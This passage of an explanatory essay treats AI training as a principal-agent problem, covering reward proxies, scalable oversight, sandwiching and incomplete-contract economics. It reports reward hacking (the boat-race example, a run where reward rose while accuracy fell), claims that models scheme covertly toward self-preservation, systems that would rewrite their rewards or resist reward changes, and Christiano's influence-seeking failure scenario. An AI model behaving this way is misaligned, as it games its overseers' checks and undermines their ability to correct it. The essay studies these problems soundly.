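# The principal-agent problem in training AI on tasks people cannot fully specify or check

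## Principals, agents and how AI models are trained

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, and cannot fully see what the agent knows or does. Economists developed the theory for cases such as employers and employees or shareholders and managers, and political scientists use it for citizens and elected officials. AI researchers have borrowed it because training an AI model is also a kind of delegation. A developer wants some work done, gives the model a signal of what counts as good work, and gets whatever behaviour the signal produces. This goes reasonably well when the developer can say exactly what good work is, or at least recognise it. For much of the work that people would now like to give to AI models, developers can do neither.

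*Hidden action*, which economists also call moral hazard, is conduct of the agent that the principal cannot observe. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, use the stock example of an employee who puts in little effort because nobody measures it. *Hidden information* is what the agent knows, and the principal does not, before they make a deal. In the stock example of a used-car market, sellers know whether their cars are good and buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car, owners of good cars withdraw, and mostly bad cars remain. Both problems can arise without bad will. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that if either side lacks information, an agent who shares the principal's goals can still do what the principal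 would not want.

With AI, the model is the agent. The principal is the developer during training and the user afterwards, though LaCroix would also allow it to be the company behind the system or the people the system affects. Reward roughly takes the place of pay. It is a number that the training process assigns to an output. Unlike a wage, it changes the agent, because an algorithm uses it to adjust the model so that outputs like those that scored well become more likely.

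Suppose an official at a medicines regulator asks a model whether a blood-pressure drug damages the liver. The model returns a thirty-page review with 140 references and concludes that the drug does not. The official can check that each cited paper exists and contains the figure the review takes from it. But the official is not a pharmacologist and cannot judge the conclusion, which depends on which studies the model left out, how much weight a small careful trial should get relative to a large patient registry with patchy follow-up, and whether five cases of liver failure are noise.

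The model's searches and the papers it discarded are hidden action, and its skill at pharmacology is hidden information. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) also makes the used-car comparison, because an organisation choosing a pretrained model cannot tell from outside how well its behaviour will match what the organisation wants. Rauba and colleagues argue that people struggle to work out what computation a model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) carry out, even though a model, unlike an employee, is a file that anyone with access can open and read. They add that the principal usually doesn't see the model's intermediate reasoning, and that the model's explanation for a decision typically comes after the fact.

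The source of any conflict of goals is less settled. LaCroix holds that a model has no values of its own, and that conflict arises because nobody can write down an objective completely and correctly. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had given them.

### The stages of training

Training a language model begins with *pretraining*, in which the developer has it repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters after each error. This produces broad ability with no particular purpose. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Its training data included a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough for it to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But when asked a medical question, it tended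 to continue the text as a random internet user might.

Developers usually continue with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, thousands to millions of them according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces an output, a judge scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The judge can be a person, another model or an ordinary program, and the choice matters a good deal.

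With *human comparisons*, people look at two outputs for the same request and mark the better one. Since people are slow, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and lets it do the scoring. In the usual version the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), fitted so that the probability of a person preferring A is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

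If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will pick A half the time. If A leads by 2, it predicts that they will pick A about 88% of the time. The formula does not depend on whether A is correct. The reward model estimates approval, which is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants.

The proxy can be a good one up to a point. Cotra describes an experiment from 2020 in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on human comparisons to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries ended up better than those that the posters themselves had written. When the researchers pushed the model too hard towards a high score, the summaries turned repetitive and offensive, and the researchers had to add a penalty for straying too far from the human-written examples. (Published results on these methods are often noisy and hard to reproduce, as Lambert (2025) warns in the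 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.)

A developer can also use an *AI judge*, commonly with a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A language model marks the output on each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the quality of whatever does the marking. For the drug review, one criterion might be whether the text discusses studies that disagree, which an AI judge can check. The official could not tell whether the review was right to dismiss those studies, and there is no guarantee that the AI judge can do better.

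Experts can steer an AI judge without grading everything themselves. In the protocols of *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), training pauses periodically so that an expert can comment in ordinary language, and the reward model that acts as the judge learns from the comments. Reward models that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much less robust. But the "expert" in these experiments was a strong language model, so applying the finding to human experts requires a further assumption.

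An *automatic checker* is a program that scores the model's work without relying on opinion, either by running the code the model wrote or by comparing its answer with the known one. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has brought large gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. It typically comes last. Verma (2026) gives the order as imitation, then human preferences, then rewards from a program in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about this kind of training.

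But the checker tests only what somebody thought to include in it. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. In the invented case, a developer could easily write a checker for the references, and training against it should produce reviews with flawless references, but it would not directly reward a correct conclusion.

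### Specifying a goal and checking a result

The official may find it hard to say what a good result is, and also hard to tell whether a given result is good. In other tasks, one of these difficulties can occur without the other.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to specify** | Sorting a list | A long proof, read by hand |
| **Hard to specify** | Recognising a bus in a photo | Judging that an AI system is safe |

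Even a task as simple as sorting a list needs a careful specification. If the only requirement is that no item be smaller than the one before it, an empty list passes. The output must also contain exactly the items of the input. A few lines of code can check both requirements.

Nobody can write a comparable rule for which patterns of pixels make up a bus, but people can still tell whether the photo shows one. Human labels and comparisons work well on tasks like this, because people recognise a good result even though they can't define it.

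The standard for a proof is clear, since each line must follow from earlier ones, but a person reading two hundred pages will still miss errors. A program can check the whole proof if it is written in a formal language, so the difficulty depends partly on the reader's tools. It is also sometimes possible to check a result without following the work that produced it. Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that could be trained using only the final win or loss, even though top players probably could not reliably recognise its moves as good.

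Safety has no such final score. People disagree about what "safe" should cover, and testing it directly would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that a lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of why some tasks are hard to train for.

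Writers usually call such tasks "fuzzy", but they use the word loosely. Cotra calls a task fuzzy if no simple algorithm could generate an adequate training signal for it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* applies the word to anything that cannot be verified easily and objectively, which does not separate tasks that are hard to specify from tasks that are hard to check. A narrower definition is more helpful. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which is about delegating safety research to AI, builds on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Leike drew in 2024 on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A *fuzzy task* is one without clear criteria for a good result. A *hard-to-supervise task* is one whose output humans systematically misjudge. The bus example is fuzzy but easy to supervise.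 Bowkis and colleagues say the same of much ordinary writing, which would explain why models have become good at it.

The word "systematically" matters in that definition because a developer can reduce random errors by asking more people and averaging their answers. If people all err in the same direction, asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain, and training then favours outputs that match the shared mistake. Whether a task is hard to supervise also depends on who is supervising. A panel of pharmacologists may be well able to judge the conclusion of the drug review even if the official cannot.

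### Scalable oversight and tasks with known answers

The phrase *scalable oversight* comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers a designer who can evaluate the true objective, but only infrequently. In its example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. No one will do that for every training run, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to measure, such as visible dirt, and the robot may learn to push the mess under the rug. The natural remedy is to make good use of a small number of careful inspections, for instance by learning which of the easier signals predict the inspection results and when they stop doing so.

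In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) redefined the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". This problem is harder because Amodei and colleagues assume that a correct verdict exists but takes many resources to obtain, while under the newer definition there may be nobody who can supply one, whatever the resources. Proposals such as debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge, are meant to get trustworthy verdicts from untrustworthy models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

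To find out whether a protocol works, researchers have to let people use it on a task they cannot judge directly and count how often they are right, which requires someone to know the correct answers. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said that a good test task should be real and too difficult for people to evaluate directly, but that such tasks normally have no ground truth.

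To get around this problem, Leike recommended planting errors deliberately, an idea from another researcher at the same workshop. The experimenter subtly damages a real answer from a model, then shows each evaluator either the original or the damaged version at random, with or without AI help. In an experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read model-written critiques, though Leike called the effect subtle. A listener objected that evaluators might learn to detect tampering rather than error. Leike agreed but left open how much this matters in practice.

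Cotra had already proposed a different design, *sandwiching*, which needs a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model, using the method being tested, and tries to match what the more capable group would have achieved. Cotra suggested having people who cannot code train a coding model, or having people who barely know French train a translation model. The experts must not take part until the end. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the non-experts may not even consult anything the experts have written. They work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and then the experts grade the result. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again.

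In the invented case, the official and some equally untrained colleagues could question the model, split the review into pieces, or have a second model explain the statistics, but they could not consult a pharmacologist or a textbook. A panel of pharmacologists would then grade their verdict.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified first trial, in which participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys stood in for the experts. On exam questions, and on questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read, people with the model's help scored about 10 percentage points above the model alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided results. The trial had only five people per task, and the researchers dropped one person from each group for performing too well. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided, compared with 57% for the others,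 and also beat the model. Leaving such people out is defensible, since sandwiching requires a gap between supervisor and model, but it shows how narrow the usable range of tasks can be. The model also had not been trained on these participants' verdicts, so it had not learned what would persuade them.

Sandwiching works only on tasks that trusted experts can judge, as Leike observed, whereas scalable oversight is meant to work beyond that point. Bowkis and colleagues suggest extending it to research problems that were solved too recently for the model to have seen the solution. Tasks with known answers are the easiest to experiment on, but they may be a poor sample of the tasks that most need oversight. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that scalable oversight research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concentrated on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025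 and made little progress. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels do not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve.

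## Economic models of hidden effort and incomplete contracts

The official with the drug review has two problems that economists usually study separately. The first is that nobody can see how carefully the model worked, which economists analyse with models of hidden action. The second is that nobody could have listed beforehand everything a good review should do, which they analyse with the theory of incomplete contracts. In both, the agent is a person who works for pay.

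### Paying for effort that the principal cannot see

Suppose a principal hires an agent for a project that is worth 20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 if not. Effort costs the agent 2, in the same units as pay, and the agent has no other offer. Neither side minds risk, so each cares only about its average payoff.

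If the principal can observe effort, it can simply pay the agent 2 for working and nothing for idling. That is just enough to make the agent willing to work, and the principal keeps 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14 on average. This is more than the 0.4 × 20 = 8 it would average with an idle, unpaid agent.

Now suppose the principal sees only whether the project succeeded. A hard-working agent can be unlucky and an idle one lucky, but the result is all that pay can depend on. Pay cannot be negative, so the cheapest contract pays nothing after a failure and some amount w after a success. The agent expects 0.8w − 2 from working and 0.4w from idling, and will work only if

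0.8w − 2 ≥ 0.4w, which means w ≥ 5.

At w = 5 the agent's average pay is 4, although the effort costs only 2. The other 2 is an *agency rent*, the amount an agent gains, beyond the minimum needed to hire it, because the principal cannot fully monitor it. The principal now keeps 12 instead of 14. The rent equals what an idle agent would collect by luck under the same contract (0.4 × 5 = 2), since working must leave the agent at least as well off as idling.

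More generally, if p and q are the chances of success with and without effort and c is the cost of effort, the rent is qc/(p − q). It grows quickly as results become less informative about effort. If an idle agent succeeded 60% of the time, the payment for success would have to be 10 and the rent would be 6. The principal would keep 8 by paying for effort and 12 by paying nothing, so it would choose to pay nothing and the agent would stay idle. Yet effort would have added 4 to the project's expected value at a cost of 2. Hidden action can therefore prevent worthwhile work as well as shift money from the principal to the agent.

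The rent also depends on the rule that pay cannot be negative. If the agent received 3 after a success and paid the principal 2 after a failure, the difference would still be 5, but average pay would be exactly 2 and the rent would disappear. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which introduces AI researchers to this literature, mentions a more drastic remedy, selling the project to the agent. The agent would pay 14 up front and keep whatever the project earned, and so would have a full incentive to work. But this requires an agent who can afford to lose 14 and doesn't mind the risk, and few employees are in that position.

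When agents do dislike risk, there is a further reason to keep incentives weak. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a model in which pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus rate α times measured performance, and measured performance is effort plus random noise. For a single task the best rate is

α = B′ / (1 + rkσ²),

where B′ is the value of one more unit of effort to the principal, r is the agent's dislike of risk, k is how fast extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If B′ and rkσ² are both 1, the agent should get half of the value of each extra unit. With a perfect measure, σ² is 0 and the agent should get all of it.

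Holmstrom and Milgrom found this account inadequate for real jobs, where employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers would respond strongly to a bonus.

### Why a bonus can make the work worse

Their explanation is that most jobs have several parts, and that a bonus also affects how the agent divides attention among them. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever was on the test. (In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave geography classes the answers to statewide tests in order to get a better performance rating.)

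A small version of the model has two activities, with efforts a1 and a2. The agent's cost is ½(a1 + a2 − 2)², so the agent prefers to exert 2 units of effort in total. The value to the principal is a1 · a2, so the work is worthless if either effort is zero. The principal can measure a1 but not a2.

With flat pay, the agent does 2 units of effort and does not care how to divide them. The principal can ask for one unit of each, and the agent has no reason to refuse, so the efforts are (1, 1) and the value is 1.

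The principal now adds a bonus of 1 per unit of a1. Moving a unit of effort from a2 to a1 earns the agent 1 and adds no burden, so the agent moves all of it. The agent then increases a1 until the burden of one more unit, a1 − 2, equals the bonus of 1, which gives efforts of (3, 0). Total effort is 50% higher than before, but the value is 0.

| Pay | Efforts | Value | Cost of effort | Value minus cost |
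|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bonus of 1 per unit of a1 | (3, 0) | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Bonus of 2 per unit of a1 and of a2 | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The last row is possible only if the principal can measure both activities. Flat pay gets less from the agent, but it is the best the principal can do when a2 cannot be measured. A smaller bonus would not help, since even a rate of 0.1 gives efforts of (2.1, 0). A better measure of a1 would not help either, because a1 is already measured perfectly in this example. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result, the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker the harder it is to measure the other activities that compete with it for the agent's attention.

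The outcome is this extreme because the two efforts are perfect substitutes for the agent. If doing more of one activity made the other easier, the case for a bonus would be stronger. The model also assumes that the agent will do some work without a bonus, because people may enjoy working up to some limit. If the agent did nothing without a bonus, flat pay would produce no work, and the argument for weak incentives would fail.

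Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the model to home renovation, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time even though delays are common and unpleasant. If attention to detail matters a great deal and the owner cannot measure it, a fixed price is the best contract of the form they consider, even when the builder does not mind risk. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers being better at specifying and monitoring quality. They admit it is also plausible that home renovation contracts lack these bonuses because homeowners keep changing the design, which would cancel the deadline.

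They also cite studies of electronics firms, which found that the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff rather than independent agents was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. This fits the model, in which measurement difficulty favours using employees on weak incentives, but the finding is a correlation, and the model explains it after the fact.

The principal can also restrict what else an agent may do on the job, or split the job so that one person does the measurable tasks for a strong bonus and someone else does the rest for a fixed wage. Splitting works only if the tasks can be separated, and often they cannot.

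Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this argument to AI. The task of fetching coffee includes not hurting anyone in the break room, though a designer may think of it as a single task. The designer of a self-driving car can easily reward a quick arrival without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the small courtesies that keep traffic moving. They suggest that the designer may have to reward quick arrival less than would otherwise be best, so that weak and unreliable rewards for cooperative driving still have some effect. In the drug review, accurate references correspond to a1 and sound judgement about the evidence to a2. A strong reward for references could make the review worse if it drew the model's effort away from the evidence.

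### How people deal with gaps in contracts

In both examples the contract covered everything that could happen, and the only problem was that the principal could not observe some of it. Hart discusses the history of this assumption in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), his lecture for the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, which he shared with Holmstrom. He recalls that formal theory dealt only with such complete contracts until the early 1980s, although lawyers had long known that real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things. An *incomplete contract* does not settle what should happen in every circumstance. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, is incomplete, because presumably neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

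Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who decides when a contract has a gap. In their simplest example, a publisher orders copies of a book from a printer under a contract that does not provide for a second print run. If a second run turns out to be profitable, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. They call this right to decide a *residual right of control*, as opposed to the specific rights that the contract lists. In their theory, owning something means holding all the residual rights over it.

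Models of incomplete contracts assume that nobody can specify in advance what to do in every possible situation. They also assume that once a situation arises, the relevant details are clear and the two sides can renegotiate at no cost. Since both sides have the same information, they always agree on whatever is best for them jointly. Ownership affects how they share the gain because an owner can withhold the asset. For example, a printer who owns the press can refuse to run it.

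How the parties to a contract will share the gain later affects what they are willing to invest now. Hart's example is a power company that builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Nobody can list every impurity beforehand. Ten years later the impurity that matters is ash, and the contract allows the mine to deliver coal full of it. The mine can then charge a high price for switching to coal with less ash, since bringing in coal from elsewhere would be expensive. Economists call this *hold-up*. A power company that expects it may decide not to build next to the mine.

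An example with invented numbers shows how buying the mine can both help and hurt. A boiler designed for this mine's coal would cost the power company 6 and save it 10. If the mine's owner can later bargain away half of the saving, the company keeps only 5 and will not build the boiler. If the company bought the mine, it would keep all 10 and build it. But the mine's former owner, who would stay on as its manager, might have an idea that would take effort worth 3 to develop and would save 5. As the owner, the manager would have kept the full 5. As an employee, the manager needs the company's permission to use the idea and can hope to keep perhaps half the saving, so does not develop it. The purchase is still worthwhile here because it gains 4 from the boiler and loses 2 from the abandoned idea. The mine should stay independent if the loss from the idea would be larger than the gain from the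 boiler.

The same reasoning applies when a government hires a private company to run a prison. Hart notes that such contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail, but leave the use of force and the quality of the guards largely open. The company can save money without breaking the contract by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. A government that runs the prison itself can forbid this. Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent, but also argues that a private warden has more reason to look for useful savings.

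Ownership would matter much less if contracts could depend on facts that no court can verify. Hart describes a scheme by Maskin and Tirole (1999) that would in theory make this possible. Suppose both the power company and the mine's manager know what it costs to produce the coal, but a court can't find out. The contract requires the manager to announce the cost. If the company thinks the figure is too high, it can challenge the manager by naming a lower one. The manager then pays a fine to a third party and gets an offer for the coal at a price halfway between the two figures.

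If the true cost is 10 and the manager announced 16, the company challenges with 10 and the offer is 13. The manager profits by accepting, which exposes the lie, and the company receives the fine. If the true cost is 16, the manager rejects the offer and the company pays a fine for the false challenge. A rational manager who foresees this announces the true cost.

Hart knows of nobody who has used this scheme, and concludes that people are not as rational as it requires. He says economists still have no workable, widely accepted theory of incomplete contracts.

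Hart's later work relies more on fairness. Hart and Moore assume that people who feel badly treated will keep to the letter of a contract but do less than their best, which they call *shading*. Suppose a buyer values a good at 20, and the seller's cost will be 10 with probability 0.8 and 16 otherwise. With a fixed price of 10, they trade only when the cost is low, so the buyer gains 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. With a flexible contract, the buyer later picks any price from 10 to 16, so they can trade at either cost. But when the cost is low and the buyer picks 10, the seller resents not getting 16. If the seller's shading then reduces the buyer's gain by 3, the buyer's average is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4, so the fixed price is better.

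Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found roughly this pattern in laboratory experiments with students. Buyers often chose rigid contracts and earned more from them, and sellers rarely shaded under them. Shading cost sellers money, so purely self-interested sellers would never have done it.

Norms can also help when a gap in a contract appears. Frydlinger and Hart (2024), in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, propose writing widely accepted norms, such as fairness and integrity, into the contract as guiding principles. Without them, two sides that both want to be reasonable may still disagree about what is reasonable, each in their own favour. The evidence in the working-paper version comes from case studies and interviews, so it is hard to tell how much difference the principles made.

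When the parties cannot agree, they can go to court. Courts interpret ambiguous terms and add terms that the parties never wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect a court to be better informed by the time a dispute arises.

### Gaps in contracts and errors in rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems are in a similar position to people drafting contracts. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to what the system does in each situation. This rule is bound to be wrong somewhere. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons contracts have gaps with reasons reward functions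 have errors.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have errors |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every circumstance | Designers can't either, so the reward ignores some side effects |
| Working out and drafting terms is costly | Engineering a better reward is costly |
| Nobody can describe a condition clearly, or a court cannot verify it | Nobody knows how to make a system learn from the desired reward |
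| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party, such as a court, to settle disputes | Designers expect a third party to complete the reward |
| One side gains by keeping quiet or leaving terms vague | Designers hide information from the system on purpose, or a future system tries to protect its current reward |

As reasons for incomplete contracts, limited foresight and limited budgets apply to AI with little adjustment. The inability to verify some conditions applies less neatly, but it matters most for work that is hard to check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an unverifiable condition to an unsolved learning problem. When a judge decides the reward in training, a more direct comparison is possible. A developer could reward drug reviews for reaching the right conclusion, but if the judge can't tell which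 conclusion is right, that condition is as useless as one a court can't verify.

In the economic models, renegotiating a contract requires the other side's agreement, and the old contract affects how much that side can demand in return. A developer can normally change a reward without the system's agreement. But the system can do harm before the developer revises the reward, so the developer has to choose between releasing the system now and waiting to learn more.

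Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that people and machines do not bargain over rewards the way people bargain over contracts. They discuss future systems that might resist a change and that designers would have to "buy out", but they call this discussion speculative. It also depends on whether an AI system can have interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making the system uncertain about what its principal wants, which gives it a reason to seek supervision.

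If errors in rewards are routine, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield believe, designers should look for the best incomplete reward they can get. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, among other ideas, a version of selling the project to the agent. A system that tags photos on a social network could be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue or publicity, as well as for the tags. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, the error probably hurt Google on all such measures. But these measures are still proxies, and they depend on so much besides the tags that they would be weak evidence about any single tag. The same difficulty arises in the hidden-action example when an idle agent often succeeds by luck.

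### Learning the norms that fill the gaps

The main proposal in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* starts from an example by Amodei and colleagues. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not cover vases. A person paid for each box would walk around the vase, even if their contract did not mention vases either. Breaking it might mean having to pay for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling guilty. The contract has an implied term about vases because both sides live in a society with norms about breaking things.

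The designer cannot solve this by adding a rule about vases, or a general rule against disturbing the surroundings. The boxes may contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, and then nobody will care about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building one community's norms into a robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want a system that can predict how the people around it would judge an action, even one its designers never considered, and that counts expected disapproval as a reason against the action. They take guilt and shame as a model because fines and lost reputation are hard to apply to a machine. Training could attach a penalty to any action that the system predicts people would condemn. Learning norms is different from learning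 what individuals prefer, since a norm is a pattern in how a group behaves.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, give a further argument for relying on norms. A company that maximises profit within the law tends to end up at the edge of what the law allows, so a small mistake in the law can do a lot of harm. They expect the same of AI systems under explicit rules, though they acknowledge that the mathematics they cite guarantees this only for simple, linear problems. They would rather convey standards implicitly, and point out that translation software improved greatly when neural networks replaced earlier statistical methods. This is good evidence that a network can learn things people find hard to put into rules, but weaker evidence that the learned standard would remain reliable once a system was training to score well on it. They also note that checking whether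 someone has followed an implicit rule takes human judgement, which is scarce when the work is hard to check.

Pharmacologists, for instance, would condemn a colleague who left unfavourable trials out of a drug review, and a model may be able to predict this. But norms work among people partly because others notice when someone breaks them, and the official would not notice. A model can learn from norms what the principal would have specified, but this does not give the principal a way to check that the model complied.

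Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield (2025), extend the proposal to language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*. They treat an action together with its reward as the contract. A model trained to be helpful may learn to give long-winded answers because these score well, which is one sign that the contract is incomplete. They say models need *normative competence*, the ability to judge whether behaviour is appropriate in a given context. A model without it might suggest an evening in a bar to someone in a place that prohibits alcohol.

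Unlike the box-carrying robot, a language model absorbs many norms from its training text. Stanczak and colleagues are more concerned that these norms are mostly Western and go out of date. A model trained mainly on text from before the Covid-19 pandemic might still treat working from home as unprofessional. Researchers have collected datasets of social norms but have done little work on whether these improve a model's behaviour.

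Besides norms, they draw on welfare economics, which offers ways to combine the preferences of people who disagree. They warn, though, that the common standard that no change may make anyone worse off can protect a majority's advantage. They also borrow from law and politics the idea of governing a model by written principles. In *constitutional AI*, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to such principles, which are rather like the guiding principles that Frydlinger and Hart would put into contracts.

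Stanczak and colleagues deliberately leave out technical details and report no experiments. They also have doubts about the comparison with contracts, because it suggests that a developer's job is to finish writing the contract. They would prefer that the people a model affects help decide its aims and keep revising those aims as their values change.

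## Whether the economic models apply to AI

A worker arrives at a job with interests such as rest, money and a career, so economists assume that the employer must give the worker a reason to put the employer's interests first. A model has no such interests before training, and any aims it develops come from training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this as a seemingly critical difference between AI systems and the human agents economists study. The designer sets an AI system's goal, so the two share it, at least in principle.

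Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield begin their answer with Omohundro's 2008 point that a system's goal comes from the reward its designer wrote, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Once training on that reward has begun, the system and the designer have different standards of success, and either can gain at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system in this position *weakly strategic*. The boat-racing program that circled for points was weakly strategic, although it had no plan to defeat anyone. A *strongly strategic* system would rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people to achieve its original goal. They argue that the economic approach is already useful for weakly strategic systems.

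This restores the conflict of interest, but other parts of the economic models still fit badly. In the hidden-action example, the principal had to pay at least 5 for a success because the agent would otherwise have preferred to idle. A model in training cannot turn the job down, and effort does not reduce its reward unless the developer makes it do so, for instance by subtracting a little for each word of reasoning. Incentive strength also works differently. A bigger bonus makes more effort worthwhile for a worker, but doubling every reward in training does not change which output scores best. Doubling matters only if the reward is balanced against something else, such as a penalty for straying too far from human-written examples. The argument about jobs with several parts carries over better, because rewarding only references can draw a model's limited computation away from judgement whether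 or not the model has desires.

Rauba and colleagues see a closer fit because they think language models do acquire goals such as self-preservation and pursue them covertly, which AI researchers call *scheming*. They argue that mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information, had already defined what AI researchers now call "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion". Shared definitions make it easier to apply results from mechanism design to AI, but each result still depends on assumptions that may not hold there.

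### The dispute between Christiano and Hanson

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways in which AI could go badly wrong without one system suddenly seizing power. In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people actually want. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. It is harder for it to learn to help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Police forces, for example, would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but would eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. People would fix such problems until the fixes became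 too complicated for them, and would then leave the work to systems that also pursue something measurable.

The other danger is a system that seeks influence. It would score well in training because a high score is a good way to get influence, so the score would not distinguish it from a system that does what people want. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He worried that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, but he was somewhat reassured that training changes a model gradually, so the model might be roughly doing the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. If such systems became common, a war or a serious cyberattack could set off more failures at once than people could recover from.

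The economist Robin Hanson took this to be a claim about agency rents and other losses from delegation. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019), he argued that such losses should grow roughly in line with the value of what agents do. If AI doubles that value, people lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation and still come out ahead. For people to end up worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the gains, and Hanson knew of nothing in agency research that supported this. Researchers had found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden information, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson counts as infinitely smart, and still produce modest rents.

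Hanson's example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable advisers, and Hanson suspects the child does better. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III in 1483, but one case is weak evidence. It would be more useful to know whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones, and whether the most capable advisers do it most often.

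The assumption that agents are perfectly rational is a weaker reason to apply these models to capable AI than it seems, because the agent only chooses the best of a few actions the economist listed. In the hidden-action example, the agent can work or idle. Even an infinitely smart agent in that model cannot fake a success or bribe an inspector. Much of the worry about capable AI concerns actions that nobody thought to list.

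### What economists had modelled by 2020

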